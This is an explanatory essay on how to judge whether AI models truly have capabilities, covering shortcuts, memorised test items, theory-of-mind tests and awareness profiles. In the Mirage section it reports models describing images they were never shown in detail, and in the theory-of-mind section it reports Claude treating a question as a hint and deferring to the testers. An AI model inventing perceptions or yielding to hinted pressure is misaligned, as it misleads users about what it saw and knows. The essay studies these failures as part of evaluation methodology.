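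Repeating each task distinguishes these readings, as it did Nadia and Tom. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. On four-hour tasks it is 0 for System E and 1 for System F, and real agents probably fall in between. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in agents' scores came from differences between runs of the same set-up. Results were much less consistent on one task, estimating redshifts in astronomy, than on the others.

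A high intraclass correlation still doesn't show that a system's failures follow task types. F would also score 1 if the tasks it always failed were spread evenly over programming and data analysis, and the manager would have no reason to prefer it for programming. To find out whether failures follow task types, the tester has to group the tasks by type as well as repeat them. METR's horizons combine all these differences in one curve, so a newer model's longer horizon could come from steadier work on familiar types, from success on new ones, or from both. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) accordingly describes the growth in time horizons as a trend in capability across generations of models, not a law about the reliability of any one of them.

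## Checking that success does not come from a shortcut

People and AI models can succeed reliably without the ability that their success suggests. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin show this with the example of Kevin, who correctly sorts a large collection of vases into genuine Ming vases and forgeries. An auction house that hires him on that record may be disappointed. He may have seen these vases before and memorised which were genuine, or he may have separated the well-preserved vases from the damaged ones in a collection where every forgery happens to be damaged.

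In both cases Kevin is using a *shortcut*, a procedure that gives right answers on the instances tested without using the ability he is claimed to have. Showing him more vases from the same collection would only measure his success rate more precisely. Giving him a new type of task might not expose the shortcut either. If the tester asked him to price the vases, he could still do well by looking at their condition, because damaged vases are cheaper.

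### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of what AI models can do. The first is *reliability*: the more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it can do it. They imagine a program that ignores what the user types and picks every word at random. It could produce a perfect answer to any question, but nobody would say that it can answer questions.

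An account must also separate *competence* from *performance*. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to recognise forgeries when the light is too poor for him to use it. Lighting is a background condition, and so is the wording of a prompt. Harding and Sharadin take a language model to be only the mathematical function at its core, so they treat even the software that splits text into chunks as a background condition.

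The last requirement is *non-coincidence*. An account must explain why accidental successes aren't evidence of an ability, and give testers a way to identify them.

Harding and Sharadin think AI researchers usually assume that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This standard meets the first two requirements but not the third, because Kevin would pass with his memorised vases. They therefore adapt the older idea that an agent can do what it would do if it tried. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across instances when its output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

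### Changing the numbers and changing the wording

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. Harding and Sharadin suggest two changes to the prompt to test whether that answer was directed at adding. The answer should change if the user replaces 23 with 24, but stay the same if he asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead.

Suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever he asks. Its answer to 23 + 34 is right, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it isn't adding. To test whether the model is just following the instruction, the tester can change the 57 in the instruction to 61 and see whether the model then answers 61.

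A model told to pick a random number from 50 to 60 fails differently. Its answer will probably change when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+", but about one time in eleven it will give the same number again, so she should try several rewordings.

An answer can pass this test and still be wrong. A student who never carries will say that 47 + 18 is 55. Her answers depend on the numbers, not the wording, so she is trying to add but doing it incorrectly, and the mistake should count against her.

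Passing the test also doesn't prove that a model is adding, because a model that multiplied would give different answers to different numbers too. Harding and Sharadin say that testers have to find changes that affect the results of the rival procedures differently. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 is a good choice, because the sum is still 57 while the product rises from 782 to 792. This case also shows that their test needs a small correction. In their version, the tester expects a new answer whenever she changes the numbers, but she should expect one only when the *right* answer changes.

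Harding and Sharadin admit that suitable changes can be hard to find. In translation, for example, any change to the text may alter the correct output, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. It can also be unclear how much a tester must reword a problem to rule out memorisation. A small change may not be enough, just as turning a familiar vase upside down probably wouldn't stop Kevin from recognising it.

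### Discarding outputs that aren't attempts

Harding and Sharadin turn their account into a procedure for testers:

1. Decide what counts as success at the task, and prepare many instances.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Under each set, give the model every instance and record its outputs.
4. Apply a test, chosen in advance, of whether each output is directed at the task, and discard the outputs that fail it.
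5. Calculate how often the remaining outputs succeed. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. If it doesn't under any, it lacks it.

Discarding refusals and copied answers keeps a tester from misjudging what a model can do. If a model refuses to write a phishing email, the tester won't count the refusal as a failed attempt and conclude that the model can't write one. The tester also won't count it as a success when the model copies an answer from the prompt.

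The procedure also lets testers use different prompts for different models. Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison may require this, since the same prompt can limit one model's performance more than another's. On this view, testing every model in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness may underestimate what some of them can do.

If few outputs remain after step 4, the result is weak evidence. Suppose a model tries only 10 of 100 sums and gets all 10 right. Its failure rate when it tries could still be as high as 26%, and those 10 sums may have been unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution about a model that tries only a narrow range of instances.

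Discarding outputs can also make an erratic system look reliable. Tom, from the earlier example, has an even chance of getting any sum right. Suppose his mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, and the tester keeps an answer only if he repeats it when she rewords the sum. He will give the right answer twice on 25% of sums and the same wrong answer twice on 2.5%. About 91% of the answers she keeps will be right, compared with 50% of all his answers.

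To avoid this, the tester can also repeat each sum in exactly the same words. If Tom's answers vary as much as they did when the sums were reworded, the rewording isn't the cause, and she has no reason to think he wasn't trying. She should report his success rate both with and without any results she discards.

In an extreme case, developers might train a model so thoroughly that it never attempts hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin accept that we would probably say the training had removed the ability. The model is like the man whose phobia prevents him from choosing a red sweet. They suggest borrowing the requirement that some suitable action be practically available to the agent, and measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce the relevant outputs.

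### BERT's word-overlap rule

The best-known example of a shortcut in a language model comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which studied four models, including Google's BERT, then one of the best. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge".

BERT got 84% of answers right on MNLI, a standard collection of problems that ask whether one sentence implies another. But a model could do well on many of them by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. MNLI's training set had 2,158 examples that fit this rule and only 261 that contradicted it. The rule fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains all the words of "The actor paid the judge" but doesn't imply it.

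McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs of sentences covering the general rule and two narrower versions of it. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers made all the sentences plausible, so that a model couldn't succeed by rejecting odd ones. Where a problem depended on how a verb is used, they chose verbs that appeared often enough in the training examples to rule out unfamiliarity as an explanation for failure.

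| What the second sentence is made of | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any words from the first sentence | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of the first sentence | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit of the first sentence | 98% | 16% |

The six separate figures show that BERT nearly always answered as the rule predicts. Their average of about 55% obscures this pattern because it is close to the 50% that guessing would give.

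Three people with training in linguistics got 97% of the problems right, so the problems were solvable. Participants recruited online got only 76%, but they did about equally well whether the rule gave the right or wrong answer, so the rule doesn't explain their mistakes.

BERT was wrong every time on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", though it probably had the grammatical information it needed to get them right. Another researcher had found that it did well on tests that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training examples, which did little to train BERT to use that information.

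They then added 30,000 problems like those in HANS to the training examples, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. But BERT might have memorised the sentence patterns, which would be a new shortcut. When they left some patterns out of the extra training, BERT did well on several of these but still got every passive sentence wrong. They also tested BERT on comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Where the overlap rule was wrong, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the patterns, but much less than its accuracy on HANS suggests.

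Larger models don't necessarily avoid the rule. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as RoBERTa, a much smaller model, after both were trained on MNLI. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B, a newer model, did best at drawing conclusions from metaphors in the collections where the two sentences shared the most wording. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from HANS because the collections also differed in other ways, such as sentence length.

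### Memorised test items

A model can also do well on a test because it saw the questions and answers during training. Harding and Sharadin mention a study which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of problems about cause and effect. Testers can look for this by giving a model part of an item and checking whether it reproduces the rest. But a model may fail to reproduce an item it has memorised, so this check can't rule out memorisation.

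Testers can also change the items so that memorised answers would be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which a model saw sixty colour codes with their names and then had to name new colours. In another version, the researchers systematically shifted all the pairings so that the names no longer matched their usual codes but the relations between the colours stayed the same.

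The correct colour name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time with the usual colour codes, 36% with shifted codes, and 13% when the pairings of codes and names were randomly scrambled. Memorised pairs can't explain the result with shifted codes, but the model was still poor at naming colours, since its top three answers left out the correct name nearly two-thirds of the time even with the usual codes.

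### Answering questions about missing images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found a shortcut in tests of whether AI models understand images. The researchers gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six standard tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail, and the researchers couldn't distinguish these descriptions from those of real images, so reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem.

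The researchers also trained a small text-only model to answer questions about chest X-rays without seeing the images. On questions it hadn't seen, it did better than all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It was built on a model released a year before the test, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It must have relied on general knowledge and on patterns in how people wrote the questions and answers.

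These results show that a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. They don't show that the leading models ignore images when they have them. A doctor who can guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and symptoms will still look at the X-ray. The 70% to 80% figure also includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 31% of its accuracy.

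Replacing the image with one that has a different right answer would be more informative. A model that reads X-rays should then change its answer, just as a model that adds should when the numbers change. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests models with wrong images as well as blank ones.

To find questions that don't need an image, testers have often told a model that the image is missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when they left out the image without comment. Such screening will therefore miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

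Another way to find shortcuts is to ask for the rule behind an answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 grid puzzles similar to those in the original ARC-AGI, each based on a simple idea such as "above and below". OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77% when it received the grids as numbers that stood for colours. People who saw the grids as pictures solved 73%.

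Some of the models' rules fitted the examples in ways the puzzles' designers hadn't intended. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked at the numbers standing for the colours, found those that appeared least often, and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right. A tester could expose this rule by renumbering the colours, because the middle colour would stay in the middle but might no longer have the second smallest number.

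When o3 was given the puzzles as pictures and had no software tools, its accuracy fell to about 6%, although many of the models' stated rules still captured the intended idea. The accuracy scores therefore overestimated the models' competence with numbers and underestimated it with pictures. A model may not have used its stated rule to solve a puzzle, but the rules matched the models' answers in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

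### A table that is never wrong

All these checks depend on finding an instance where the shortcut and the real ability give different answers. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that if no such instance exists, behaviour can't show which one a model is using.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that imitates his aunt Bertha's conversation by looking up replies in an enormous table. He thought the machine would have no intelligence, however sensible its replies were.

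A table of all 8,100 two-digit sums raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A machine that used it would never make a mistake, and its answers would change with the numbers in every case. Harding and Sharadin would probably say it can add two-digit numbers. They think it would be fair to say Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase, or used a rule of thumb that was right about all of them. We often judge people the same way. An adult who knows by heart that seven eights are fifty-six can multiply seven by eight, even if she never works it out.

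However, a teacher may want to know whether a pupil can work out sums, because the pupil will soon have to add larger numbers. The table can't work out sums, and it has no answer to 823 + 134. So whether a shortcut that never fails counts as a competence depends on whether the claimed ability is to get right answers or to get them in a particular way.

Whether Kevin has the ability also depends on which vases "never fails" covers. If every existing forgery is damaged, he can judge all existing vases correctly by their condition, but he will misjudge any new forgery in perfect condition. That matters to an auction house that receives new vases every week. If the auction house showed him only vases he had memorised, Harding and Sharadin would say that he had the ability in that job, though not in general.

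Yetman makes a similar point with a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by an unfamiliar route. She may use a map, try every road, or take every right turn in a city where that happens to lead to the school. We can't tell which from her arrival alone. Closing a road might help us find out, since the right-turn rule could then fail while a good map would still work.

A table of sums soon becomes too large to store as the numbers get longer. There are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers. A system that succeeds on randomly chosen twenty-digit sums isn't looking them up in a complete table, though it may be using some other shortcut.

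Yetman reports an experiment that rules out a lookup table in a different way. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. It learned to choose legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then retrained it without a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on games that included those lines. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, which it couldn't have done by repeating sequences it had seen.

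### Looking inside the system

When two procedures give the same answers, researchers can sometimes tell them apart by examining a model's internal activity. Block's machine, for instance, would contain a separate entry for each conversation. To examine a language model, researchers often use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some fact from the numbers inside the model as it runs.

Nanda and colleagues used a probe on Othello-GPT's internal activity to read which squares were empty and which player held each of the others. They then altered that activity so that a piece appeared to have changed sides, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is better evidence than the probe alone that the model uses the state of the board to predict moves, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

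They also found that late in a game, the model often selected a move before it had computed the board position. Nearly every empty square is a legal move by then, so the model can usually pick a legal move without computing which player holds the other squares. It seems to track the board at some stages of the game and use a shortcut at others, and we can't tell from its 99.98% success rate when it switches.

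Probes can also rely on shortcuts. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activity. The probes' accuracies ranged from about 72% to 97%, but fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases below chance. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Testers therefore have to check probes on new kinds of instance, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT.

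*Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for answers that models give without relying on the image. It labels an answer as suspect if the model gives a very similar one when the image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that the probes predicted this label with 45% to 98% accuracy, depending on the type of probe and the test. But a model may use the image and still give the answer it would have given without it, so even a probe that predicted the label perfectly could be wrong about whether the model had used the image.

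Negative results are harder to interpret. Yetman points out that a probe may fail to find information that the model can use, and that altering one part of a model may have no effect because another part does the same job. Outside testers may also lack access to a commercial model's internal activity.

It is often easier to look for a case where the rival procedures give different answers. To find out whether Kevin judges vases by their condition, the auction house only needs to show him a few well-preserved forgeries that he hasn't seen before.

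## What success and failure show about competence

Suppose a student claims that she can add two-digit numbers. Her teacher gives her ten sums with the totals filled in, such as 23 + 34 = 57, and asks whether each total is right. The student answers all ten correctly. She may be able to add, or she may have guessed. She may also have checked only the last digits (3 + 4 = 7 in this example), which works as long as every wrong total in the test ends in the wrong digit. More questions like these will help the teacher rule out guessing, but the teacher has to ask a different kind of question to rule out the shortcut.

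### How much each result counts

To choose between competence and a rival explanation, the teacher can compare how probable the student's result is under each:

new odds = old odds × P(result | competence) / P(result | rival).

P(result | competence) is the probability of the result if the student can add. Here are some invented probabilities.

| Result | If she can add | If she guesses | If she checks only last digits |
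|---|---|---|---|
| Judges one total correctly | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Judges ten totals correctly | 82% | 0.1% | 82% |
| Works out a total correctly herself | 90% | almost 0% | 20% |

Ten correct judgements are about 840 times more probable if the student can add than if she is guessing. A teacher who initially thought guessing a hundred times as likely as competence should now think competence about eight times as likely as guessing. But the ten judgements are just as probable if the student checks only last digits as they are if she can add, so neither they nor a thousand more like them would change the odds between those two explanations.

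The teacher then asks the student to work out 47 + 18 herself, a new type of task. A student who knows only about last digits has to guess the rest of the answer. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds of competence by 90/20, or 4.5. If the teacher had thought competence and the shortcut equally likely, she should now be about 82% confident that the student can add. If she had thought the shortcut nine times as likely, perhaps because a tutor had drilled the student for this test, she should be only 33% confident.

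A wrong answer would be stronger evidence against competence than a right answer is for it. The student has a 10% chance of answering wrong if she can add and an 80% chance if she uses the shortcut, so one wrong answer lowers the probability that she can add from 50% to 11%.

But suppose the teacher reads the sums aloud in a noisy room, where a student who can add would fail 40% of the time. If the shortcut still fails 80% of the time, one failure lowers the teacher's confidence only to 33%. A success also counts for less, raising her confidence to 75% instead of 82%.

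Repeating a noisy test may not help. Suppose a third of the students who can add are slightly deaf and always fail in the noisy room, while the others fail 10% of the time. Together they still fail 40% of the time. If the odds that a student can add were even before the test, they are still about even after five failures in a row, because a student who used the shortcut would probably have got at least one sum right by luck, while one who couldn't hear the questions would have failed all five. The teacher would learn more by writing the sums on the board than by reading out another five.

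Testers rarely know these probabilities. The shortcut's success rate on the new type is usually the hardest to estimate, because the tester may not have thought of the shortcut.

### The robustness strategy

Some researchers use failures on new tasks to argue that language models lack mental capacities that people have attributed to them. Grzankowski and colleagues call this argument the *robustness strategy* and set it out roughly as follows:

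1. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed robustly at every type of task for which that capacity suffices.
2. The model fails at one of these types of task.
3. The capacity is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, even on the other types, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

The tutor who came to doubt his arithmetic student reasoned this way. The argument is only that something else now explains the successes better, which doesn't prove that the capacity is absent.

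The first step needs a qualification, because almost every task requires more than one capacity. We can apply the argument only if control tasks or other evidence suggest that the model has whatever else the task requires.

The last step also combines two separate claims, one about whether the failure should lower the teacher's confidence and one about which explanation is best. If she was 90% confident that her student could add, one failure in the noisy room should reduce her confidence to about 82%, but competence is still easily the best explanation.

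### False-belief tests

Researchers have often used the robustness strategy to debate whether language models have a *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. The standard test, the false-belief test, comes from a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In their version, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Van Duijn and colleagues report that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard as the place Maxi would look, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

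In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, passed tests like this one. Since the classic stories are widely available online, a later version of his study used forty new ones, written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with slightly altered stories in which the character no longer has a false belief. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she believes that it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones. We would expect this of a model that had learned to give the false-belief answer to any similar story.

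Newer models do much better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested versions of GPT-5, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that reason in writing before they answer. Because the models might have seen Ullman's stories during training, the researchers wrote fourteen new ones, two for each of seven kinds of alteration. On ten of these stories, each model earned between 85% and 100% of the marks. Claude earned 100%, but only 70% when the researchers turned off its written reasoning.

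All the models scored zero on the other four stories, except GPT-5, which got half marks on two of them. Two of the four stories used transparent containers, and the other two placed an object *on* something instead of *in* it. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, so he should see where it is. Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

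De Haan and colleagues suggest that these alterations are harder than they seem because the reader has to picture the scene. But a model that only recognised the story's general pattern would make the same mistake. A tester could ask what Adu can see as he walks in. If the model mentions the flower on the suitcase and still says Adu will go to the chest, difficulty in picturing the scene doesn't explain its answer. The tester should also check that people give the intended answer, since some may think Adu would go straight to the chest out of habit.

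True-belief stories, in which the character is not mistaken, are a useful check on this. The same paper includes other researchers' results for older models on a set of paraphrased stories. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones, while GPT-4o got 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. A tester who used only false-belief stories would have thought that o1-preview had mastered the task.

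Answering questions about stories is also just one way to use a theory of mind. Someone who notices that her opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock will start playing paper. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a game in which two players have different preferences and do best by taking turns. GPT-4 could explain this solution when asked, but didn't take turns when it played. For an AI agent that works with people, acting on a correct prediction matters at least as much as making one.

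### Failures with another cause

Grzankowski and colleagues object that a model may have a capacity and still fail for an unrelated reason, such as when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe several such reasons for failure, including unequal task demands like those Hu and Frank studied.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation to work out the answer. In one example, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model first judged that the jars were too big, but switched to the glow sticks when researchers let it run more internal steps. The model and the question were the same, so the first answer was poor evidence of what the model could work out.

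Another possible cause is interference from something the model learned earlier. Researchers trained a small model on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The model developed a general method, but sums it had memorised earlier still interfered with its answers to new ones until further training removed them. A tester who looked only at those answers would have missed the general method.

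Anyone can blame a failure on an obstacle, so whoever does so should predict what would happen without it. Such predictions are sometimes correct. In one verb-matching test, people had received extra context but models had not. When Andrew Lampinen revisited the test and gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

The *reversal curse* is a similar case. A model that has learned who a celebrity's parent is may be unable to name the celebrity when given the parent's name. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the same models easily reverse such facts when the facts are in the prompt. The failure therefore comes from how a model stores what it learned in training, and isn't evidence that it can't understand the relation.

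Some evidence from false-belief tests, however, suggests a weakness in the capacity itself more than an obstacle to using it. From the internal activity of several models, researchers could read both the actual situation and what a character believed about it. The models represented the actual situation fairly consistently, but their representation of the character's belief changed with details of the wording that shouldn't matter.

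Testers can find it hard to remove an obstacle to a model's performance without giving the answer away. De Haan and colleagues told Claude about Jake, who puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its written reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When they asked why, it corrected itself, and they gave it half marks. They think it had the ability but didn't reliably reach the right answer. But "why?" can sound like a hint that an answer is wrong, and Claude seems to have taken it that way, since it began by agreeing that they were right to question it. To judge what the correction shows about competence, a tester should also record how often the same question makes a model abandon a right answer.

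### Errors that people make too

People also make predictable mistakes on tasks they seem able to do. Many people who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this *Moses illusion* to language models' answers to an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even in versions where the mother had died in the crash, or where the wording emphasised that the surgeon was a man.

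If we don't conclude from the Moses illusion that people can't understand questions, we shouldn't conclude from the riddle that models can't reason. A critic can reply that we have other evidence about people. Someone who falls for the illusion will usually say "Noah" if we ask who built the Ark, and will see the mistake when we point it out. We should test a model the same way by asking whether the surgeon in the altered riddle could be the boy's mother. If it says no, its first answer was probably a slip like the human one. If it defends the answer, the comparison with people is much weaker.

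The *Wason selection task*, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, is a harder case for the critic. In a typical abstract version, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and you have to pick the cards you need to turn over to test it. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4.

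In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox compared an abstract version of the Wason selection task with one about drinking. In the drinking version, each card stands for a person in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22", and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Checking the rule requires turning over only "beer" and "16". Nearly three-quarters of the students got this version right, while none solved the abstract one.

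Both versions have the same logical form, so a capacity for reasoning about "if" should suffice for both. By the robustness strategy, the students' failures on the abstract version should make us doubt that they used such a capacity on the drinking version. They may have relied on their experience of catching rule-breakers instead. This conclusion may well be right, and if it is, the Wason task is no objection to the strategy. But we then have to accept that people, too, can succeed without the general capacity that their success suggests.

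We could instead say that the students can reason about "if" but that unfamiliar content gets in the way. We would then have to consider the same explanation when a language model does badly with unfamiliar content. The two versions may also be different types of task, since students check whether a rule is true in one and who is breaking it in the other.

The size of the effect matters when we compare people with machines. In an experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. They consider this gap much larger than we would expect from a system with a robust understanding of the task. Yet the gap for students in the Wason task is nearly twice as large, and we don't usually say that they have no understanding of rules. The comparison shows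 that content can have a large effect on people too, but the tasks are too different for it to show that GPT-4 understood the code.

### How new a test has to be

Grzankowski and colleagues also object that nobody has said how much a task must differ from a model's training data to be a fair test. If the difference is too small, the model may succeed from memory. If we demand a very large difference, we may be asking more of models than of people, whose results also depend on practice and on how the tester presents the problem.

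This is a good objection to many claims of success, but a weaker defence of a model that has failed. If a student can't do a sum that closely resembles one she has practised, we don't need to know exactly how new it was, because its familiarity should have made it easier.

Like the shifted colour codes, Ullman's alterations make a memorised answer wrong, so we don't have to decide how new the story is. A story with new names and a new setting may look less familiar, but a model can still succeed by giving the usual answer if the solution is the same. The best test would change the names, the setting and the solution, since a model may have learned about Ullman's alterations by now.

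### Human standards for machines

These comparisons raise the question of whether people are a suitable standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of judging animals and machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* gives the example of a researcher who credits a language model with competence only if its grammar is near-perfect, but dismisses people's grammatical mistakes as slips. We could excuse mistakes as slips in both cases or count them in both, but it would be unfair to excuse only people's.

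A different bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to assume that a model's method can't be general just because people don't use it. They judge competence by how general and flexible the method is. On their view, a model with its own general way of adding can add, but one that looks up its answers in a huge table can't, even if it is just as accurate on the sums in the table.

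One could object that human thought is the only sensible standard, because people are our only clear example of thinking in language and models learned from what people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start with human thought. They suggest using human abilities as a guide to what to look for, and revising our list of abilities as we learn how models work. We may end up with categories that fit machines better than current ones like "reasoning" or "memory".

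However, this also weakens some arguments in favour of models. Human exams are short because we know which abilities usually go together in people. If someone can explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, we can be fairly sure that they can recognise one. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that defined the scheme correctly and then failed to use it, in ways that no person who could define it would. A correct definition is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person. We shouldn't assume that a machine can do everything that a person with the same exam results could do, any more than we should expect it to fail where people fail. Until we know which abilities go together in a model, we have to test more of them separately.

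### From abilities to minds

Grzankowski and colleagues don't think the robustness strategy rules out mental states in language models, and they defend a view they call *modest inflationism*. People readily describe chatbots as knowing or wanting things. On this view, that is some evidence that the descriptions are correct, though other evidence can outweigh it. How much more evidence we should ask for depends on the mental state.

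On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, belief may require little more than an internal state that represents something and influences behavior in the right way. A model could meet this condition without feeling anything. Some experiments test for such states. Van Duijn and colleagues report that two small models represented a character's belief separately from the actual situation, and that altering these representations changed the models' answers, even on other theory-of-mind tasks. Strictly, this is evidence that the models had and used states representing *someone else's* belief, which is the kind of evidence Fodor's account requires.

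Attributing such states to a model can also be more informative than describing how it works. If a model solves the Maxi story because it has a theory of mind, it should also do well on other tasks that require one, which we can test. Saying that it is "just predicting the next word" doesn't help us predict its results, because a language model does that whether it succeeds or fails.

Fodor's account may be wrong about human belief, which may also involve feelings or self-awareness. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the account would still describe a real, simpler kind of mental state, which a model could have. A sceptic might accept all the evidence about that state and still refuse to call it a belief. Further tests of the model would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what belief is. It would help if both sides said which kind of belief they meant.

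Grzankowski and colleagues are much more cautious about consciousness, which a system has if there is something it feels like to be that system. Many theorists think consciousness requires emotional sensitivity, self-awareness and a high degree of integration between different kinds of information, all of which are hard to establish even in animals. A model's statement that it is in pain is poor evidence of pain, because the model has learned from countless human descriptions of pain. If the model would be just as likely to say this whether or not it felt anything, the statement doesn't change the odds that it is in pain, just as the ten judgements didn't change the odds between adding and checking last digits.

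The teacher could change the type of question for the student, but it is much harder to find a new type of question that tests for consciousness. A model may produce convincing text about grief and boredom as well as pain, but its training data covers those subjects too. We would need a task on which a conscious system and an unconscious one would behave differently, and researchers disagree about what that task would be.

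Meertens and colleagues propose that evaluators of AI systems ask about *awareness* instead. They use the word for a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuing a goal, without implying that the system has experiences. They suggest five provisional dimensions: awareness of space, time, the system's own physical state, its own processing, and the actions open to it. A system can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, so the result is a profile rather than a verdict on whether the system is aware.

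For example, one warehouse robot may be able to tell only which quarter of the floor a box is in, while another can locate it exactly. The first robot may be able to diagnose a fault in its arm, while the second can detect only that something is wrong. A manager can use these differences to decide which robot should fetch boxes and which can work without a mechanic nearby. Meertens and colleagues would test each ability with several tasks adapted to the machine, since one success could come from a trick and one failure from an unsuitable task.

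These profiles are more useful to the manager than an argument about consciousness. But they can't be used to decide whether it would be wrong to damage the robot, which is one reason people ask about consciousness. The word "aware" may also mislead the public, since many people use it to mean "conscious". Meertens and colleagues cite a survey in which frequent users of a chatbot attributed more experience to it than infrequent users did. A report that calls a robot "aware" should therefore explain which abilities the word refers to.
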